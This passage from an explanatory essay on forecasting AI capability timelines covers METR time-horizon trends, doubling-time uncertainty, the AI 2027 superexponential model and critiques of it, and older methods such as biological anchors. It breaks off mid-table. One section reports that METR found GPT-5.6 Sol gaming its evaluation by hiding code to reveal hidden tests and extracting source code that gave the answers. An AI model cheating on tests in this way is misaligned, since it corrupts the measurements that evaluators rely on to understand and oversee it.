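Recent growth could also be temporary. Since 2024, AI companies have trained models to carry out long sequences of actions using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. Kwa and colleagues say this training may have given a one-time boost from easy improvements, though they think it is more likely to raise the growth rate. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. Companies can increase reinforcement learning spending much faster than their total computing budgets, but only until it makes up a large part of the total.

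Recent models may be a better guide to how fast future models will improve, because future models will resemble those of 2025 more than GPT-2. Early models could barely act as agents. Kwa and colleagues assigned GPT-2 a score of zero on every longer task without running it, so its horizon comes entirely from questions that take people a few seconds. They also found that o3, a model from April 2025, was further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006).

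A different kind of data also supports a faster rate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, without using the time people take on tasks. They found that the best models gain 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. To relate the scale to METR's, they fitted this conversion, with the horizon in minutes:

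horizon = exp( 3.69 × capability − 4.58 )

A gain of 0.55 units a year then means a doubling time of 125 days, or 102 to 152 days across the interval. This is close to METR's 131 days for models since 2023, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the conversion was fitted to METR's own horizons. The range of 102 to 152 days also leaves out any error in the factor of 3.69. The projected capability of 4.4 units in October 2028 converts to about 1,900 hours, close to a working year.

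Forecasters cannot tell from past horizons which rate will hold, because that depends largely on whether the gains from new training methods continue. They can express this uncertainty by giving the doubling time a probability distribution. Suppose the doubling time is lognormally distributed, with an 80% interval of 89 to 197 days. Its median is then 132 days, almost exactly METR's rate since 2023, and the wait for a working-year horizon has a median of 3.1 years and an 80% interval of 2.1 to 4.6 years. Assigning 80% probability to the range of 89 to 197 days is a judgement, and a forecaster who thinks growth might speed up further or stall should use a wider interval.

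### Errors of level and errors of slope

An error in the starting horizon shifts the forecast date by a fixed amount, while an error in the doubling time changes the whole wait proportionally. Under exponential growth, a starting horizon that is wrong by a factor of k moves the date by log₂ k doubling times. A factor-of-two error therefore moves it by one doubling time, which is 6.5 months at the rate since 2019 and 2.9 months at the rate since 2024.

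Kwa and colleagues work through an example with o1, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 39 minutes. If horizons double every 218 days, a model with a one-month horizon would arrive 4.8 years after o1. Halving o1's horizon adds 0.6 years to this estimate, and doubling the doubling time adds 4.8 years.

The effect of a measurement error on the forecast depends on which models it affects. If METR's tasks happen to be easier for AI than other tasks of the same length, every model's horizon is too high by a similar factor, and the slope of the trend stays about the same. If the error affects only the newest models, the slope changes. This could happen because the human times for long tasks are mostly guesses. According to METR, only five of the 31 tasks in the new suite that take people eight hours or more have a measured human time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026)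 needed measured lengths and had to drop 66 of the suite's 162 tasks outside the sub-minute set.

Suppose the long tasks take half as long as METR believes, so that Opus 4.5's true horizon is 160 minutes, while the horizons of 2024's models are correct. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes. The horizon would then have doubled five times between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5 instead of six, and the doubling time since 2024 would be about 106 days instead of 89. The wait for a working-year horizon would grow by more than eight months, from 2.1 to 2.8 years. Halving every model's horizon would add only 2.9 months. In his January note for METR, Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with the point that a consistent error in the lengths of long tasks could distort estimates of how much progress accelerated in 2025.

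### How modelling choices move the horizon

In March 2026, METR published a note on how much its horizons depend on the fitting method. Until 3 March, METR's fitting program had mistakenly included a regularization term, a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The penalty tended to raise strong models' horizons and lower weak models', so it exaggerated the growth trend. If it inflated the latest horizon by the full amount and did not change the earliest, it added about 0.3 doublings to the six since early 2024, which would make the doubling time about 5% too short. METR's January table predates the fix.

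METR then tried about a dozen ways of fitting success against task length for Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the longest horizon at the time. The alternatives included curves with thicker tails, curves that level off below 100% success, and simple rolling averages. Across reasonable methods, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. The estimates were so sensitive because no task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, so little data constrained the far end of the curve, and occasional failures on easy tasks could flatten it. Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though this change could only improve the model's record.

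The human times are noisy as well. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest probably include many whose lengths METR has overestimated, just as the top scorers on a noisy exam include many who were lucky. This inflates the horizons of the most capable models. To gauge the effect, METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to no noise. This cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

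When the test included only unpublished tasks, most models' horizons stayed within 5% to 10% of their usual values, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%. Almost all of the difference came from a few published research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR suspects the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can change a model's estimated horizon.

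METR compared the curves' accuracy using leave-one-family-out cross-validation. It removed one family of tasks from one model's results, refitted the curve, predicted the model's success on the missing family, and repeated this for every family and model. A logistic curve with a single steepness β for all models gave the best predictions. Estimating a separate β for each model added more noise than information. With a shared β, the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same for every model, and models differ only in h.

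Nguyen and Fithian confirmed the result on a larger set of scores. The shared slope beat separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. Replacing the straight-line effect of log task length with a flexible curve, also shared by all models, improved accuracy further. METR had tried fitting a flexible curve to each model separately, which did no better than the shared logistic. Sharing helps because the few extra parameters are then estimated from the results of all the models. The new curves moved the horizons of some older models, those with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, outside METR's 95% intervals.

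The repeated attempts also provide less information than the same number of independent attempts would. If attempts were independent, a model would pass every attempt or fail every attempt on about 60% of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that this happens on 83% of tasks, so later attempts usually have the same result as the first.

These tests compare how well different curves predict which tasks a model will complete. They don't use release dates, so the curve that predicts best gives a better estimate of each model's horizon but no evidence about which doubling time will hold.

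### GPT-5.6 Sol's three horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and could not settle on an estimate of its horizon because the model cheated so often. On one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and on another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had run in its standard setup.

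METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures, which gives a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. That estimate is too low if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting the attempts as successes gives more than 270 hours, but credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding them gives 71 hours, but it removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

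If the horizon doubles every 131 days, counting from METR's report, it would reach a working year in early 2029, early 2028 or mid-2027, depending on which of the three horizons we start from. The table compares the differences between these dates with the errors in the March note.

| Change in method | Effect on horizon | Date shift at 197 days per doubling | At 131 days | At 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
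| Fixing the regularization mistake | 20% lower | 2.1 months | 1.4 months | 0.9 months |
| Changing the curve, Opus 4.6 | Factor of 1.5 | 3.8 months | 2.5 months | 1.7 months |
| Correcting for noisy task lengths, Opus 4.6 | 36% lower | 4.2 months | 2.8 months | 1.9 months |
| Using unpublished tasks only, Opus 4.6 | 40% lower | 4.8 months | 3.2 months | 2.1 months |
| Leaving out cheating instead of failing it, Sol | 6.3 times higher | 17 months | 11 months | 8 months |
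| Counting cheating as success instead of failure, Sol | At least 24 times higher | 30 months | 20 months | 13 months |

For Opus 4.6, any one of these choices moves the date by less than five months, compared with the two and a half years between the longest and shortest waits in the January table. For Sol, the scoring rule matters about as much as the choice of window. The table shows only the effect of an error in level, with the slope held fixed. A forecaster who added Sol to the regression at 270 hours would also steepen the line, which would make the predicted date even earlier.

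METR nevertheless judged that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a reasonable way to assess one model, but a forecaster who uses the trend to choose among Sol's three horizons cannot then count that horizon as new evidence for the trend.

### Checks on a published forecast

A reader can first check whether a forecast gives an interval for its starting value. titotal criticized the AI 2027 model partly because it gave none. If a forecast uses only a single number, anyone can repeat the calculation with both ends of METR's published interval. For Opus 4.5 that interval is 170 to 729 minutes, so at 131 days per doubling, reaching a working-year horizon would take between 2.6 and 3.4 years.

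A good reason for choosing a data window is one the forecaster could have given before seeing the fit. "Models trained to act as agents" is such a reason, provided the forecaster also says which model was the first. "The period since growth sped up" isn't, because it selects the data by their result. Showing several windows also helps. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of AI coding agents and the software business, extends lines fitted to data since 2019 and since 2023 to the same 2,000-hour threshold, which shows how much the date depends on the window.

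They repeated the fit 10,000 times with different random selections of AI models, and they note that the resulting error bands reflect which models entered the fit but not which tasks METR used. They also followed METR's rule of omitting horizons above 16 hours, where measurements are unreliable. Leaving out models because their results are high tends to flatten the line, and error bands built from the remaining models don't correct for that.

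To carry the error all the way through, a forecaster redraws the tasks, recomputes every horizon, redraws the models, refits the line, and starts each projection from the horizon in that same draw. In a rough calculation with the doubling-time distribution above, adding the error in Opus 4.5's horizon widens the 80% interval by about 2% for a working-year horizon and by about 17% for a 40-hour horizon, which is less than three doublings away. A well-measured starting value therefore matters far more for a forecast of the next year or two than for a forecast of 2030.

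## Setting parameters that the data do not determine

METR's results narrow the doubling time to within a few months, but they contain almost no information about some other parameters in a long-range forecast. Nobody has measured what time horizon a superhuman coder would need, or whether doublings get easier once tasks take people months. Forecasters must still give each of these a value, and leaving the doubling difficulty growth factor, d, out of a model is the same as setting it to exactly 1.

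### How to recognise an undetermined parameter

A forecaster can compare a parameter's prior with its posterior, the distribution that results from combining the prior with the data. If the two are almost the same, the data have added little. If the prior is very narrow, the two will be close whatever the data are, so it helps to repeat the calculation with a different prior.

Suppose a series has eleven evenly spaced measurements over six years, with an average doubling time of 207 days and noise of one doubling. The curvature of the series then gives d with a standard error of about 0.06. Suppose the best-fitting value is 0.95, and two forecasters have priors with means of 0.85 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.03. After using the data, their means are 0.87 and 0.99, so most of their disagreement remains. The horizon becomes infinite after 7.7 times the present doubling time if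 d is 0.87, and after 100 times the present doubling time if d is 0.99.

The other test is to fix the parameter at several values and refit everything else each time. If the fit gets no worse, the data do not determine the parameter. This often happens with the ceiling of a logistic curve when the data come from the curve's early, steep part. The second forecasting method in AI 2027 needed a date by which AI would score 1.5 on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks from METR, when the best score was about 0.6. When titotal let a program fit the whole logistic curve, it put the ceiling near the scores AI had already reached, which would mean AI never reaches 1.5. Lifland and Jurkovic had set the ceiling by judgement, using a normal distribution with mean 2.0 and standard deviation 0.25. They reported that moving the ceiling by 0.25 changes the date by only about half a year.

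That check covered too narrow a range. As titotal points out, AI would never reach the target if the ceiling were 1.4. The chosen distribution gives only a 2% chance of a ceiling below 1.5. But Lifland and Jurkovic had also averaged METR's estimates of the highest achievable score on each task, and got 1.67. A distribution with that mean and the same spread gives a 25% chance that AI never reaches the target.

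Even a precise estimate from past data may not apply to the future. If the noise in the series above were half a doubling, the standard error of d would be 0.03, small enough to distinguish 0.92 from 1. But the estimate would still rest on the assumption that nothing else bent the curve, and the growth of reinforcement learning since 2024 may have done so. The estimate would also come from horizons of seconds to hours, whereas the forecast depends on horizons of months to years.

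### Where to look for a value

Direct measurements take priority over other sources, which all need an extra assumption to connect them to the parameter. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated how long companies would take to make a capable AI thirty times faster and cheaper than human researchers. They cut their estimate from 6.9 months to 4 because METR's data showed that AI agents were already about five times faster than people on METR's tasks and perhaps five to ten times cheaper.

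If nobody has measured the parameter, a forecaster can measure something related and convert the result into an estimate. For example, to estimate how long AI would take to learn to work without outside feedback, Lifland and Jurkovic looked at how much RE-Bench scores fall when a program can't pick the best of several attempts. Converting lost points to months was still a judgement. Lifland's median was 6 months and Jurkovic's was 3, while forecasters from FutureSearch gave 18.

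When the data do not determine a parameter, a forecaster can estimate it from a reference class, which is a set of similar past cases. For its newer model, the AI Futures Project needed to estimate how quickly AI would get better at choosing research directions, so it looked at how fast AI had moved from weak to strong human performance on other measures. The estimate depends on which cases the forecaster counts as similar.

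Forecasters can also take parameter values from structured expert judgement, in which several people answer the same question separately and the organiser combines their answers by a rule fixed in advance. In the risk analyst Roger Cooke's method, experts also answer test questions with known answers, and those whose intervals prove accurate and informative get more weight. The AI Futures Project used a much looser version to estimate how much past AI models had sped up AI research. It took the geometric mean of six people's estimates, which gave a 9% speedup for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All six had worked on the forecast or with the project, so their errors were probably similar. The wording of the question also matters. According to the project, answers in a 2023 survey of AI researchers changed greatly depending on whether the survey asked for the chance of a milestone by a given year or the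 year by which the milestone had a given chance of happening.

The forecaster's own guess comes last, and readers need to know that it is a guess and how wide its range is. AI 2027's documentation showed a fitted RE-Bench curve that reached 1.5 in 2026, but the program used intervals the forecasters entered by hand. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. titotal objected that the documentation implied the fitted curve went into the program. The AI Futures Project replied that the forecasters' differing intervals showed otherwise, but it added a sentence saying that the fit had informed the forecasts without fully determining them.

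### From 0.9 to 0.92

Lifland and Jurkovic's original rule for superexponential growth was that "each successive doubling takes 10% less time", which sets d at 0.9. For subexponential growth, each doubling took 10% more time. They were unsure which type of growth would occur but gave no range for the rate within each type. Lifland's probabilities therefore amounted to a prior of 45% on d being exactly 0.9, 45% on 1 and 10% on 1.1. titotal called the 10% change in doubling time seemingly arbitrary, since the forecast never explained it. Lifland added a range in a May 2025 update.

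Lifland later tried to estimate d from his own experience of coding projects. He judged how hard it would be for AI to progress between various task lengths, without seeing what his answers implied for d, and then worked out the implied values:

| Comparison | Implied d |
|---|---|
| Going from 1 to 4 hours against going from 1 to 4 weeks | 0.93 |
| Going from 1 to 4 weeks against going from 1 to 4 years | 0.7 |

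In working time, an hour and a week are 5.3 doublings apart, so with a d of 0.93, the step from one to four weeks is about two thirds as hard as the step from one to four hours. A week and a year are 5.6 doublings apart, so with a d of 0.7, the step from one to four years is about one seventh as hard as the step from one to four weeks.

Lifland answered without seeing the implications, which kept him from steering his answers towards a date he already believed. But the answers come from one person, and they conflict with the model, which uses the same d at every length. Lifland tried other functions and found none about as simple that matched his intuitions better. He knew the implications when he settled on a median of 0.92. He chose it partly because 0.7 reproduced past horizons poorly and partly because 0.7 seemed too aggressive compared with other trends.

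The forecast dates would be earlier if d, the ratio of each doubling time to the one before, fell as tasks got longer. Suppose the horizon is now one hour and the next doubling takes six months. The horizon reaches 1,024 hours in 42 months if d stays at 0.92, but in 35 months if d is 0.93 for the first five doublings and 0.7 after that.

### How far d moves the date

If the present doubling time is T and each doubling takes d times as long as the one before, n doublings take T × (1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d). The table gives this total in years when T is six months, leaving out any speed-up from AI-assisted research. Going from 15 minutes to Lifland's original threshold of ten years takes about 16 doublings.

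| d | 10 doublings | 16 doublings | 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| 0.92 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| 0.99 | 4.8 | 7.4 | 9.1 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 1.1 | 8.0 | 18.0 | 28.6 |

The value of d also determines how much the threshold matters. Raising the threshold from 10 to 20 doublings adds only about 17 days when d is 0.7, because the later doublings take almost no time, but more than twenty years when d is 1.1.

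In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Kwa estimates that varying d moves the Automated Coder date between 2028 and 2049, almost the same range as in his January note. He doubts that anyone can determine d accurately, because the time horizon is too poorly defined. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project found a smaller effect with his own settings. Changing to purely exponential growth delayed his Automated Coder date by five years, to 2034. When he combined exponential growth with the faster doubling time of about four months seen since 2024, the date was 2030. He was unsure whether to hold his other settings fixed, because a different d would also change how he interprets a long horizon, and therefore which horizon an Automated Coder needs.

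### Whether horizons must become infinite

The first argument for a d below 1 appeared in Kwa and colleagues' original paper. If an AI could complete every task that human experts can, at any length, with at least 80% success, its 80% time horizon would be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity at a finite date, so if such an AI ever arrives, the horizon must grow faster than exponentially at some point.

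In a passage that titotal quotes, the AI 2027 forecast expresses uncertainty about this argument, because the horizon depends on an AI's absolute success rate, not on whether it does better than people. If success keeps falling towards zero as tasks get longer, the horizon stays finite even for an AI that outperforms everyone. Suppose that each hour of work carries a small chance ε of a mistake that the AI cannot undo. The chance of completing a t-hour task is then (1 − ε)ᵗ, and the 80% horizon is about 0.22/ε hours. Halving ε doubles the horizon, which is infinite only if ε is zero. If developers halve ε at regular intervals, the horizon grows exponentially and d is 1.

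The AI Futures Project now answers this doubt by noting that its definition gives the AI as much time as a person would take, and computing power in proportion, so a longer task leaves more room for repeated attempts. Its example is a human coder sped up 100 times. If the coder can make 100 independent attempts, each with probability p of success, and can recognise a success, the overall chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is above 80% when p is more than 1.6%.

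Both conditions are hard to meet. Nguyen and Fithian found that an AI's repeated attempts at the same METR task are far from independent. Success is also hard to recognise when a project's goals are vague. The AI Futures Project thinks a superintelligence is much more likely to have an infinite horizon than a finite one, but it doesn't dismiss the finite case.

titotal finds an infinite horizon implausible when taken literally, because it would mean tasks that a person could finish only with infinite time. A physicist commenting on an AI Futures Project post made a simpler objection. A superhuman AI only needs a horizon longer than anything one person could achieve in a lifetime, and exponential growth can reach that. A 40-year career is about 80,000 working hours, 13.9 doublings above Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon. At 131 days per doubling, that takes five years.

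Accepting that horizons will become infinite tells a forecaster little about the value of d, because any value below 1 leads to infinite horizons. If d is 0.99, 16 doublings take only 7% less time than under exponential growth. The AI Futures Project concedes that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before horizons become infinite, though it expects the change to become visible earlier.

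In his January note for METR, Kwa agrees that the argument for eventual superexponential growth is good, but he considers horizons of months or years ill-defined. Most projects of that length involve working with other people, while every task in METR's suite is self-contained. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone. Two test suites could reasonably use different definitions, which could produce different trends and therefore different values of d.

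### Whether skills for long tasks generalize

The AI Futures Project's second argument is that short tasks depend mostly on specialised knowledge, which differs from one task to the next, while long tasks depend more on planning, breaking work into parts, and noticing and correcting mistakes. A worker uses these skills repeatedly within a project, and they carry over to other projects. An AI that improves at them should therefore get better at many long tasks at once, so doubling the horizon should take less progress when the horizon is already long. Lifland expects the effect to become substantial when tasks take weeks to months.

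titotal doubts this, especially for language models, which learn from enormous numbers of examples. Tutorials and worked solutions are plentiful for short tasks and scarce for long ones. An amateur can often do a week's job by copying code, while a year's project needs someone with years of experience. Lifland and Jurkovic's original forecast had already raised a similar doubt, noting that AI had so far solved tasks more through knowledge than through general reasoning.

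The available measurements don't support the argument that doublings get easier as the horizon grows, but they don't cover the lengths that matter most. In Fithian's results, a tenfold increase in the horizon is harder for AI at 30 minutes than at 3 minutes, which suggests that doublings get harder within METR's range. This doesn't contradict Lifland, who expects doublings to get easier at longer lengths, but it gives no reason to think that change has begun.

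The AI 2027 forecast also used two weaker arguments. The first was that companies now release models sooner after training than they used to. titotal showed that if the early models were finished long before release, true growth was slower than it appears on METR's chart, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument. The second was that growth has been faster since 2024. The AI Futures Project now gives this little weight, and Kokotajlo notes that other benchmarks, which nobody expects to grow superexponentially, sped up at the same time.

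The two main arguments justify giving some probability to values of d below 1, but neither supports 0.92 in particular. Because the predicted date depends so much on d, a forecast should show the date at d = 1 and at several values on either side.

### Biological anchors

In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. No one had built such a system, so she used quantities from biology as anchors. If the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in a person's first billion seconds, or 32 years. She estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed about 10⁴¹. Other anchors fell between these, and Cotra weighted them by judgement. She then projected when someone could afford that much computation,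 with a median date of 2050.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in 2021 that the brain's computation places no useful limit on what a machine needs, because the requirement depends on the method and nobody knew what the method would be. He compared the argument to inferring that an AI would need 20 watts of power because the brain uses 20 watts. He also cited the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 had used estimates of the brain's computation to predict human-level AI by 2010.

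The AI Futures Project thinks brain-based forecasting has a surprisingly good record compared with other predictions from the time. It cites Moravec, along with Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who both predicted around 2000 that human-level AI would arrive in the late 2020s. This evidence is still weak, because Moravec's first date was wrong and he later moved it to 2040, and the dates Kurzweil and Legg predicted have not arrived.

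The clearest errors were in the inputs that people could measure. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. In 2024, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that this computation had halved about every eight months for language models. Over five years, the first rate cuts the requirement about 4-fold and the second about 180-fold. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that a less capable AI would be enough.

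A later model by Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, took its computing requirement from Cotra's method and added the effect of AI on research. Its original median was 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, both computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than the model assumed, and updating those assumptions moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. These updates don't test the anchor itself, because no one has yet trained an AI of the kind Cotra described.

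### Semi-informative priors

Davidson had earlier tried to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI) with almost no information about AI itself. His 2021 report on semi-informative priors used only facts such as when the field began and how often comparable research efforts succeed. Each year of research counts as a trial that may produce AGI. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/N, then after n years of failure

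chance of success next year = 1/(N + n)

chance of success within m years = m/(N + n + m − 1)

Davidson dated the start of serious AI research to 1956, and his central estimate for the chance of AGI in the first year was 1 in 300. The years 1957 to 2020 counted as 64 failures, so the chance for 2021 was 1 in 364, or 0.27%. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 was 16/379, or 4.2%.

The 64 failures barely change the annual chance, so the forecast depends mostly on N. Davidson chose N by looking at reference classes, such as ambitious technologies that a serious research field was trying to develop. He considered first-year chances from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 reasonable, which give a 1.5% to 8.9% chance by 2036. He also defined trials by the amount of research and computing instead of by calendar years. Because both were growing quickly, this raised his overall estimate to about 8%, with plausible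 values from 1% to 18%.

The method makes clear where its main parameter comes from and guards against treating a long record of failure as proof that success is impossible. But it leaves out how capable AI already is, so a forecaster with good evidence about current capabilities should give its prior little weight.

### Judgement with and without a model

titotal thinks the AI 2027 model has neither the conceptual grounds nor the validation against data that would justify basing decisions on it. titotal declined to offer an alternative, on the grounds that turning shaky beliefs into yearly forecasts would only "cement overconfidence". The advice was to choose plans that would still work under extreme uncertainty.

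The AI Futures Project agrees with that advice but thinks it is hard to follow without numbers. Someone who is extremely uncertain about when AGI will arrive could spread the probability evenly over the next thousand years, or could give some weight to AI company executives who expect it soon. Lifland gives the example of deciding whether to go to law school, which depends on how likely AGI is to arrive before the degree pays off. Refusing to estimate that probability often amounts to assuming that AGI is far away.

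The history of the AI 2027 model provides evidence for both sides. Corrections and improvements, many of them prompted by titotal and another critic, moved Lifland's median for a superhuman coder in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. They also cut the probability of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. Changes that large support titotal's warning against basing life decisions on the model. But the critics could find the errors only because the project had published its assumptions and code.

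Forecasters have also used judgement to adjust their models' results, and models to revise their judgement. Lifland's overall median in April 2025 was 2030, later than either of his two models gave, because he expected the factors they left out to cause delays. By the end of the year, he thought his own date looked more accurate than the models' dates. Kokotajlo, by contrast, adopted later dates because he trusted the new model more than his intuition. It is not yet known which forecasts were right.

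A forecaster can most easily justify using a number that has neither conceptual grounds nor validation when the decision can't wait and the alternative is an unstated number. The forecaster should then say what the decision would be at each end of the range. If it changes between d = 0.9 and d = 1, it depends on a guess. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast gained a disclaimer that it relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

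### Measurements that could replace guesses

New time-horizon data will improve estimates of d only slowly. With a current doubling time of six months, the next five doublings take 30 months if d is 1 and 25.6 months if d is 0.92. Misjudging the last horizon by a factor of two would cause an error about as large as this 4.4-month gap. Longer tasks would help, but Kokotajlo worries that building them and timing people on them is becoming too expensive for METR to continue.

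Kokotajlo and METR's Kwa favour measuring uplift, which is how much faster people work with AI. Researchers can measure it in a randomized trial by choosing at random which tasks people may use AI for, then comparing completion times. One trial gives the current uplift, and a series shows how it grows. Kokotajlo would like a good study every six months so that he could project when AI will make every engineer ten times as productive. These studies wouldn't measure d, but they could make the forecast depend less on it.

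METR's first trial, published in 2025, shows why measurement is worthwhile. Sixteen experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on average when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. In February 2026, METR reported that developers from that trial were 18% faster with AI, but the interval ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. METR considered the new result unreliable because many developers declined to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The developers who benefit most from AI may be the least willing to join, which would make the measured uplift too small.

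Kwa writes that researchers could also give older models the jobs that people now give to newer ones, count how many kinds of work companies automate each year, or use transcripts of people working with coding agents to judge how hard the tasks were and whether they succeeded. In the January note for METR, he adds that converting a time horizon into a research speed-up requires knowing how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and coding by hand. Researchers could get these times from screen recordings or software logs while people keep using AI, but they would still have to estimate how long the same work would have taken without it.

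## Comparing growth curves that fit the same data

The doubling difficulty growth factor is defined only for a curve whose doubling times change by a constant ratio. Other curves fit METR's horizons about as well but give very different dates, so forecasters need to justify their choice of curve separately.

### Four candidate curves

In the table, H0 is the horizon at the start and t is the time since then.

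| Curve | Horizon at time t | Doubling time | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | H0 × 2^(t/T) | Constant, T | Finite at every date |
| Quadratic in the logarithm | H0 × 2^(Bt + At²) | Shrinks if A is positive | Finite at every date |
| Superexponential with an end date | H0 × (1 − αt/T0)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α)) | Each is 1 − α times the last | Infinite at t = T0/α |
| Logistic | C / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))) | Nearly constant, then lengthens | Levels off at C |

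An exponential assumes a constant growth rate. The quadratic adds a parameter, A, so growth starts at B doublings a year and that rate rises by 2A every year, as it might if some input to research kept increasing. On the curve with an end date, each doubling takes less time than the last by a fixed proportion, so infinitely many fit into a finite time. The logistic assumes a ceiling, C, and its percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. It is steepest at its inflection point, time m, when the horizon is half of C.

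The quadratic with a positive A and the curve with an end date are both superexponential, but only the curve with an end date becomes infinite. As titotal points out, infinitely many curves grow faster than an exponential, so an argument that growth will speed up doesn't support any particular one.

### Deriving the AI 2027 curve

Lifland and Jurkovic defined their superexponential curve only by the rule that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. titotal turned this rule into a formula for the horizon at any date.

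Let α be the reduction, so that α = 1 − d, and let T0 be the first doubling time. The formula for the total time of n doublings is then

t = T0 × ( 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ ) / α

Solving for n gives the number of doublings completed by time t:

n = ln( 1 − αt/T0 ) / ln( 1 − α )

The horizon after n doublings is H0 × 2ⁿ, so

H(t) = H0 × ( 1 − αt/T0 )^( ln 2 / ln(1 − α) )

The exponent is negative because ln(1 − α) is negative, so the horizon grows as the bracket shrinks and becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at t = T0/α. AI 2027's central settings were a starting horizon of 15 minutes, a T0 of 4.5 months and an α of 0.1. These give an exponent of −6.58 and an infinite horizon 45 months after the start. The table compares this curve with an exponential that has the same starting horizon and first doubling time. The comparison leaves out any speed-up from AI-assisted research.

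| Months after the start | Exponential | AI 2027's superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours (5 working years) |
| 42 | 161 hours | 14 million hours (6,800 working years) |
| 45 | 256 hours | Infinite |

After a year, the two horizons differ by about 20%, well within METR's error bars for a single model. Two years later, the longer one is about 150 times the shorter.

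The formula has no meaning past 45 months, because it then raises a negative number to a fractional power. When titotal entered a date in 2030, the answer was a complex number. titotal accepts that a curve can be a useful approximation over a limited period even if it fails later. The AI 2027 program also stops using the curve once it reaches the superhuman-coder threshold.

### Whether the starting horizon should matter

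The end date, T0/α, doesn't depend on the starting horizon, H0. titotal objected that the forecast would therefore predict superhuman coders before 2030 even if today's AI had a horizon of a nanosecond and the threshold were a trillion years. A Reddit user tested this by changing the program's starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still in 2026, although the median was 2035.

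The change adds 36 doublings, which would delay every threshold by more than 13 years on an exponential with a doubling time of 4.5 months. On AI 2027's superexponential curve, it delays Lifland's ten-year threshold by only eight months, because the later doublings take almost no time.

In its reply, the AI Futures Project said that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the ease of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is, not on the date. An AI with a shorter horizon is at an earlier point on the same curve, where doublings are slower, so the whole curve should move to the right. If the starting horizon is k doublings lower, the first doubling time becomes T0/(1 − α)^k. The table applies this rule to AI 2027's central settings.

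| Starting horizon | First doubling time | Time to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4.5 months | 3.75 years |
| 1 minute | 6.8 months | 5.7 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 16 years | 163 years |

The rule removes the absurd result and follows from the project's reasons for expecting superexponential growth, which concern the skills that tasks of a given length require. But it doesn't help if the starting horizon is wrong because of a measurement error that affects every model equally. If all of METR's horizons were ten times too long, the measured doubling time would stay the same. Correcting the error would lower H0 but give the forecaster no reason to change T0, so the end date would still be 45 months away.

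The choice of α matters far more. Reducing it from 0.1 to 0.05 moves the end date from 45 months to 90.

### Two fits with different futures

titotal also fitted two of the candidate curves to METR's data up to early 2025. For the curve with an end date, the best fit had a starting horizon of 9.5 minutes, a first doubling time of 0.3855 years and an α of 8.38%. For the quadratic, it had the same starting horizon, with A = 0.1 and B = 2.17 when t is in years. The table gives the horizons that these parameters imply before and after the start in 2025.

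| Years from the start | Quadratic | Curve with an end date |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.8 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| −4 | 4.2 seconds | 4.0 seconds |
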